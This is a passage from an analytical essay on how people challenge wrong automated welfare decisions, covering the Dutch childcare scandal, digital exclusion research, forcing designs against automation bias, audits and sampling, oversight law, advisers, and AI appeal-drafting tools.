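Skill could help parents who had paid everything to prove it, which gave them a defence on the facts, at least if officials read what they sent. Many parents said that they had sent documents repeatedly and couldn't find out what was missing. Good record-keeping might also have kept a parent out of trouble in the first place. But a lawyer, journalists, members of parliament and parents who persisted for years exposed the scandal, and they contributed mostly legal knowledge, political access and stamina.

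Automation played a limited part. A risk model selected applications for closer checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then made the decisions and applied the rule. A literature review attached to the Civil Justice Council's *Futures Group Report on Digital Disadvantage* (2025) says that faulty data led the authorities to wrongly accuse 20,000 families. (The Council advises on the civil courts of England and Wales.) I think blaming faulty data is too narrow, because accurate data about the missing €400 would still have led to a demand for €9,000.

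### Two harms, or one badly designed service?

Sofia Ranchordás, a professor of public law, argues that digital inequality denies vulnerable people their rights twice. In *Connected but Still Excluded* (2022), she describes the two harms as follows:

1. Ethnicity and socioeconomic status can lead a system to give people a bad score, such as a higher risk of welfare fraud.
2. The same people often lack the access to technology, information, time and skills they need to deal with a digital government, so they are worse placed to respond.

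The blog post *Automation of Public Services and Digital Exclusion* (2020) argues that people who don't know how the authorities collect data about them can't defend themselves on equal terms against an accusation of welfare fraud.

Her chapter reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how often both harms affect the same person, but it does give an example of how the second can happen. People who get their decisions through a Dutch government portal can lose track of the e-mail notifications and miss the deadline for objecting. The Council of State took a strict line on such delays in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted that special circumstances could excuse them. Under the 2017 approach, a person who could have won on the merits could lose because she hadn't checked her mailbox.

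Finnish research from 2026 suggests that the problem may lie in the infrastructure rather than in people's digital skills. Parviainen, Teräsahde and colleagues interviewed designers, project managers, civil servants, politicians and other experts about Finland's online employment services. According to Tampere University's summary, *Digital skills won't save us if the problems stem from infrastructures*, the interviewees saw the platforms mainly as administrative tools for reducing face-to-face service and collecting data. The services recommend jobs based on a skills profile, but the tick-boxes don't necessarily let jobseekers describe what they can do. Some developers struggled to explain even the basics of how the recommendations work.

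The researchers analyse this as epistemic injustice, which means treating people unfairly as sources or users of knowledge. In *Epistemic Injustice and Government Information Systems*, Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich apply the same idea to automated decisions that are unfair because some groups know less than others. Parviainen and her colleagues conclude that better digital skills alone won't solve the problem.

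The conclusion sounds right to me, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. The researchers spoke to the people who design and run the services, not to jobseekers, and they didn't compare skilled and unskilled users or study challenges to decisions. Some of their findings point the other way. They report that the platforms suit digitally competent people, who are also better placed to learn how the systems work and game them. According to the experts, some migrants can hardly use the services without help. But some of the obstacles aren't about skill. A person without online banking credentials may be unable to log in, which a digital skills course can't fix.

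The two accounts differ less than the Finnish paper's title suggests. Ranchordás also wants governments to question what they digitalise and to keep offline alternatives of equal value. The harm from risk scoring that she describes has little to do with digital skills. The risk model counted a parent's lack of Dutch nationality against her, however good she was with computers.

How much skills could reduce the combined harm depends on how well reviews work. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 200 of every 10,000 better-off claimants and 600 of every 10,000 poorer ones. In one country, reviews correct 12% of these errors for the better-off and 1.2% for the poorer, as in the earlier example. In another, they correct 80% and 30%. The table shows how many people are left with a wrong decision.

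| Per 10,000 claimants | Reviews correct few errors | Reviews correct many |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off | 176 | 40 |
| Poorer | 593 | 420 |
| Poorer, if they got corrections as often as the better-off | 528 | 120 |
| Poorer, if the system wrongly refused them no more often than the better-off | 198 | 140 |

In this invented example, when reviews correct few errors, giving the poorer group the same chance of a correction reduces its uncorrected errors by only 11%, while fixing the scores reduces them by two thirds. When reviews work well, an equal chance of correction reduces them by 71%, slightly more than fixing the scores does. The pattern would hold more widely, because being able to respond helps most when reviewers are willing to correct errors. The Dutch case before 2019 therefore fits the Finnish researchers' diagnosis better, and a missed e-mail about a winnable appeal fits Ranchordás's.

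Robodebt is an example of both. Its design averaged people's earnings, which hurt those with irregular earnings. The demand for old records then hurt those who couldn't produce them.

### Digital skill, or everything that comes with it

The Civil Justice Council asks how to separate digital disadvantage from the other disadvantages people face in getting justice, but doesn't claim to have an answer. It points out that a person can be good with computers and still not understand the law or tribunal procedure. Many people don't realise they have a legal problem until it is too late, so they never reach the website.

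The best evidence it cites is a survey analysis by Denvir and Selvarajah. They measured digital capability with questions about tasks such as using e-mail and judging whether information is accurate. They measured legal capability by whether people could recognise a problem as legal, look for help, find a way to resolve it and push for wider change. Digital skill and legal confidence were not associated, which is a little surprising, since one might expect education to raise both. Suppose the finding holds, and 60% of people have the digital skills for an appeal and 50% have the legal confidence. Only 30% would then have both, and a digital skills course for everyone would raise that to 50% at most.

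In a pilot of face-to-face support for people using the British courts' online services, 68% of appointments concerned appeals about benefits or child support, according to the Good Things Foundation's *HMCTS Digital Support Service* (2020). Many of the barriers these users faced would have existed on paper too. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, cites a survey that found a high need for digital help with online justice. The same person can have both problems, and someone who asks for help with an online form may need more help with the form itself than with using the web.

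Other differences between people are just as hard to separate from skill:

- **Money.** Higher earners were more likely to recall using the digital channel in the British survey. They can also afford a reliable connection, and can wait longer for a decision.
- **Language.** People whose main language wasn't English or Welsh used the online route less and waited longer, though the Ministry of Justice urges caution because few appellants answered the questions about their background. The language barrier could cause both results without any lack of digital skill.
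- **Health.** A disability may make a website harder to use, and it may also be the subject of the appeal. Comparing appellants with and without health conditions therefore compares different kinds of case.
- **Trust.** In their overview of recent research, Saikkonen and Choroszewicz (2025), in *Fostering Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States*, describe a Finnish study of people in mental health rehabilitation. Digital burdens made them distrust the authorities and feel unreliable and inferior. Distrust may thus be a result of earlier failures as well as a reason not to appeal.
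- **Help.** Saikkonen and Choroszewicz also report that Dutch people with low literacy often rely on relatives or neighbours to use digital services. An appeal that arrives online may say more about the neighbour's skills than the appellant's.

Studies of people who have already appealed can't tell these apart, however many cases they include. Researchers would have to start with a sample of refusals, check which were wrong, test the skills of the people refused, and follow all of them, including those who don't appeal. They could then offer randomly chosen groups help with the portal, the argument, or both.

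Even then, the answer would apply to one office at one time. In her dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) concludes from her interviews that people's capacity to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties, and isn't something they simply possess. Marta has the same digital skills whether or not her caseworker answers the telephone, but she is likely to get her wages counted correctly before the month is up only if the caseworker answers.

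## Arrangements that need less skill from the individual

Marta's benefits office could correct more of its mistakes without making her or her caseworker better with computers. It could change what the caseworker sees on his screen, check his decisions afterwards, or have someone review a refusal without Marta having to ask. Some of these arrangements may still help skilled people most, which matters if the aim is to rely less on skill.

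### Deciding before seeing the score

The office could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded his own decision. With no red flag to go by, he would have to look at the wage records. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts a mental shortcut and makes a person think while deciding. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

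Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI, which was right on three questions out of four, offered suggestions with explanations. In some rounds the advice appeared at once. In others, participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they removed the right ingredient.

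| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did far better on those questions. Forcing made no difference to the overall score, perhaps because people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. On those questions, they removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that, if the rates held in an office, forcing would improve overall accuracy only where the system was wrong in more than about a fifth of files. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, so that threshold is very uncertain. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so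 the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting 30 seconds.

To see who benefited most, Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong advice about which ingredient to remove from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Only the first group clearly improved on the whole task, which included choosing the replacement. The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But the groups' gains in spotting the right ingredient were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points, and testing each group separately can't establish that one gained more than the other.

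Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy on loan decisions between people with a high and a low need for cognition, but tested explanation styles rather than forcing.

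Enjoying hard thinking is separate from digital skill, so a caseworker who is excellent with spreadsheets may still hate being slowed down. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects people doing routine work to abandon designs that slow them down. Even if the software requires caseworkers to enter a decision before it shows the score, they can enter an arbitrary one just to see it.

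A better-designed screen might also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. This is another reason to show the two wage reports beside the flag.

### Testing caseworkers with planted errors

According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, auditors found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted the system blindly, or the system may usually have been right. If it was right 95% of the time, a perfect officer would have agreed with it 95% of the time.

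Planted errors can separate the two explanations. Airports already use them to test security staff. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake dangerous items to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she caught them. *The Supervisor* presents it as a way to keep operators alert, but gives no figures for how well it works.

The benefits office could do the same with invented claims in which the system has counted one employer twice. It would also have to include correctly scored claims to show how often caseworkers override the system needlessly. The test would need many files. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That range is too wide to judge one person, but 30 caseworkers with 20 files each would give a useful figure for the office.

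Applicants don't have to do anything for a test like this, so it doesn't favour skilled ones. But it covers only errors that somebody has already thought of. An office that plants test cases with double-counted wages won't discover from them that its model overstates the risk of cleaners who change employers. And if managers punish caseworkers for every error they miss, caseworkers will protect themselves by overriding the system more often, including when it is right.

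### Checking a random sample

The office could look for errors that nobody has anticipated by drawing refusals at random and having an experienced official decide them again from the original documents. Every refused applicant would then have the same chance of having the decision checked, whether or not she can use the portal. The office could also use the sample to estimate how many unchallenged refusals were wrong, which it cannot do from appeal statistics.

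Suppose the office refuses 10,000 applications a year and 400 of the refusals are wrong. A careful check of 500 refusals will find about 20 errors, which puts the error rate at 4%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. The office can correct those 20 but still doesn't know who the other 380 people are.

If 12 of the 20 errors involve wages counted twice, the office can search its records for everyone with two wage reports for the same month. Sampling helps most people indirectly, because the office uses a pattern found in the sample to locate their files.

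A sample can miss errors that affect a small group. If 200 of the 10,000 refusals went to people who had recently arrived from abroad, a sample of 500 would include about ten of them. Even if the system wrongly refused a tenth of that group, there would be about a 35% chance that the sample contained none of those errors. The Supervisor therefore recommends representative samples that can reveal differences between groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that checks usually happen after the decision has taken effect, by which time Marta may have lost her flat.

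The Supervisor also suggests collecting feedback from affected people through forms, surveys and anonymous reports. This feedback could reveal problems that nobody in the office sees, but it again favors people with more skill, because a person has to find the form and suspect an error before she can report one. A random sample would also include people who would never have complained.

### Checks on the people who check

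Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it goes out, such as Marta's caseworker, from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. He expects both groups to suffer from a lack of competence and bad incentives.

Laux takes his answer from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and let courts review what governments do because they don't assume that every politician is honest. Laux argues that this built-in suspicion gives people a good reason to trust the system. He wants the institutions that oversee AI to work on the same principle, which he calls institutionalised distrust.

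This would require Marta's office to justify its use of the scoring system, publish evidence that its human checks work, and disclose whether its human review was genuine or symbolic. Outside auditors would serve for limited periods, because a firm hoping to win the next contract has a reason to be lenient. No single body would control the whole process, and applicants could go to court.

Laux also recommends that several people decide together. The Supervisor describes two ways to arrange this. A second official can review the first one's decision, or both can decide independently so that the first judgement doesn't sway the second.

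How the office combines its officials' judgements matters a great deal. Suppose each official independently catches 30% of wrong refusals and wrongly objects to 5% of correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong refusals stopped | Correct refusals questioned |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 5% |
| Two officials, either can object | 51% | 10% |
| Three officials, any one can object | 66% | 14% |
| Three officials, majority vote | 22% | under 1% |

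A majority vote makes matters worse here because each official misses most of the errors, so anyone who spots one is usually outvoted. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements, and would add a third if competence were the aim. But he warns that groups can amplify individual mistakes, and that the decision rule needs careful design. The figures in the table are optimistic, because three tired officials who see the same red flag will tend to miss the same errors.

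Laux's principles can conflict with one another. Replacing auditors regularly makes them harder to influence, but it also removes people who have just learned how the system works. He suggests some rotation combined with a minimum standard of competence. He offers a framework for designing oversight but doesn't measure whether offices that follow it correct more decisions. The Supervisor mentions a study suggesting that it may not work where an organisation's norms are biased.

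### Testing whether oversight complies with the law

Inspectors will need a way to check whether an office meets the AI Act's oversight duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. One is a checklist covering points such as whether the operator has learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. The other is an experiment in which operators supervise the system for a set time while researchers record which faulty outputs they detect and correctly override.

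Marta's office could easily pass the checklist. Her caseworker may have attended the training and had a stop button, yet he still confirmed a wrong refusal. An experiment could reveal this failure, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results from one office may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test when the software is updated or staff leave. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standard-setters to be reluctant to accept the cost.

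Langer and colleagues propose combining checklists with experiments, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. But a clear result can still be wrong, so it might be better to start an experiment when planted errors or random checks suggest that staff are missing a lot. This would also spare small firms the expense of an experiment if their checks worked.

Neither method works well for judgements about fairness, which often have no agreed right answer to test against.

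### A second look before the refusal takes effect

An affected person would need the least skill if a human reviewed every adverse decision before it took effect. Marta wouldn't have to notice the score, find the error, log in to the portal or request a review. She would depend on the reviewer to find and correct the error.

But the caseworker already gave her refusal this kind of review by looking at the file and confirming the result. A second official with the same screen and the same workload would probably confirm it too. The table compares a quick second look with other ways of checking the office's 10,000 refusals, 400 of which are wrong. It assumes that a careful check takes 15 minutes and finds every error, while a quick look takes two minutes and finds one error in twenty. It also assumes that 600 of the refused applicants had two wage reports for the same month, and that the system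 wrongly refused 240 of them.

| Arrangement | Careful or quick | Staff hours | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 500 | Careful | 125 | 20 |
| The same sample, then a search for double wages | Careful | 268 | 248 |
| Review of every refusal | Quick | 333 | 20 |
| Review of every refusal | Careful | 2,500 | 400 |

The quick review of everything costs more than the sample and the search together, and corrects far fewer errors. It could also do harm if the office told applicants that two officials had examined every refusal. The numbers are invented. The search has an advantage only if most errors have a cause that the office can look up. If every error had a different cause, only the careful review would correct most of them.

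The office could improve the review by asking Marta a question before it decides. It might write or phone to say, "Our records show wages from two employers in January. Did you receive both?" She could then use what she knows about her own life without having to start a dispute. This approach also resembles the British loan experiment in which nearly everyone spotted a false fact when the true and false versions were on the same screen. The principle behind it is already in EU law. Under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU institutions must hear a person before taking an individual measure that would affect her adversely.

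The timing matters even if the result is the same. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had to offer people on welfare a hearing before stopping their payments, which let them keep paying the rent while they argued their case. But the ruling concerned people already receiving benefits, and Marta is a new applicant.

A second official also won't help much if the rule itself is bad. Ten careful reviewers applying the Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare would each have reached the same harsh result.

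### Advisers, offline routes and complaints for many people

An adviser can read Marta's refusal, ask the office for the wage reports and submit the challenge through the portal for her. She then does not have to find the error or do most of the work of contesting it, but she still needs to know that advisers exist and be able to get an appointment.

It is hard to measure how much advisers improve the chance of winning, because they may choose the strongest cases. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak avoided this problem in a randomised trial published in 2012. They found that an offer of help from Harvard's student legal-aid service made no statistically significant difference to whether claimants won appeals over unemployment benefit in the United States. This may be because the judges in such hearings ask the questions themselves, so claimants need less skill. But the trial covered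 people who had already sought help with an appeal, so it can't show how many others would have let a wrong refusal stand without an adviser.

Offline routes spare Marta from using the portal, but she still has to find the error, unless someone at a counter opens her file and finds it with her. The office has to pay for staff and opening hours, and it may be tempted to let the paper queue grow longer than the online one.

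An organisation can also complain on behalf of many people, so individuals don't have to notice the system themselves. A tenants' association that sees 30 similar refusals may suspect a common cause when none of the 30 tenants does. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists complaints to market-surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act, among the Act's remedies. Article 85 lets both individuals and organisations complain, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the article doesn't require it to reverse anyone's refusal. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or go to court for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without being asked.

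In the Netherlands, civil-society groups and a trade union challenged SyRI, a government system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people for possible fraud. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The government didn't automatically tell people that the system had flagged them, so few could have brought the case alone. A ruling like this can stop a bad method for everyone, but it can take years and doesn't correct the decisions already made.

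### AI tools that explain decisions and draft appeals

Marta could also photograph her refusal letter and ask a chatbot what it means and how to answer it. This might save her an evening of writing, and could help even more if she finds official language difficult. But the chatbot can work only with what she gives it. If she gives it only a letter that says "income above the limit", it may write a fluent argument that the office used the wrong limit. If she also uploads both wage reports, it has a fair chance of noticing that they describe the same payment.

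These tools may not reach the people who need them most, since older people use generative AI far less than young people do. Eurostat's figures cover AI use for any purpose, so they don't measure who uses it to challenge a decision. Advisers who use the tools for their clients could narrow the gap.

Companies' success rates are weak evidence that their tools change outcomes. Insurers in Medicare Advantage reversed about 80% of appealed refusals in 2023, so a service that won 80% of its appeals against American health insurers might not be improving its users' chances. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The regulator alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. A proper test would offer a drafting tool to some people with a refusal, chosen at random, and not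 to others, then compare how many in each group challenged the refusal and how many won.

The main objection is that such tools replace one skill with another, because somebody has to check what they write. In a British tax case from 2023, Mrs Harber appealed against a penalty without a lawyer and gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions in support. An AI system had invented all nine. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this and didn't know how to check. Chatbots have improved since then, but a person who can't check a legal citation still can't tell whether it is reliable.

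Checking facts may be more manageable. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about whether claims were true. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. They said this evidence was the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right, so people without special training do check when checking is easy.

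Participants used the evidence less when the AI also explained its verdict in ordinary sentences, but they returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier work that put the evidence behind links to other websites, and participants there opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. A drafting tool for Marta should therefore put her payslip next to each sentence about her wages. She can check those sentences without knowing any law, but an adviser would have to check the legal argument.

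If drafting an appeal takes five minutes, many more people will appeal, including some with weak cases. Suppose that of every 1,000 people refused, 60 now appeal and 40 win, but with AI tools 300 appeal and 100 win. The success rate falls from 67% to 33%, even though appeals correct more than twice as many decisions. An office that looked only at the success rate might conclude that people were abusing the system. Unless it hired more reviewers, each appeal would get a fifth of the time it gets now, which could make the appeal a formality, like the caseworker's first check.
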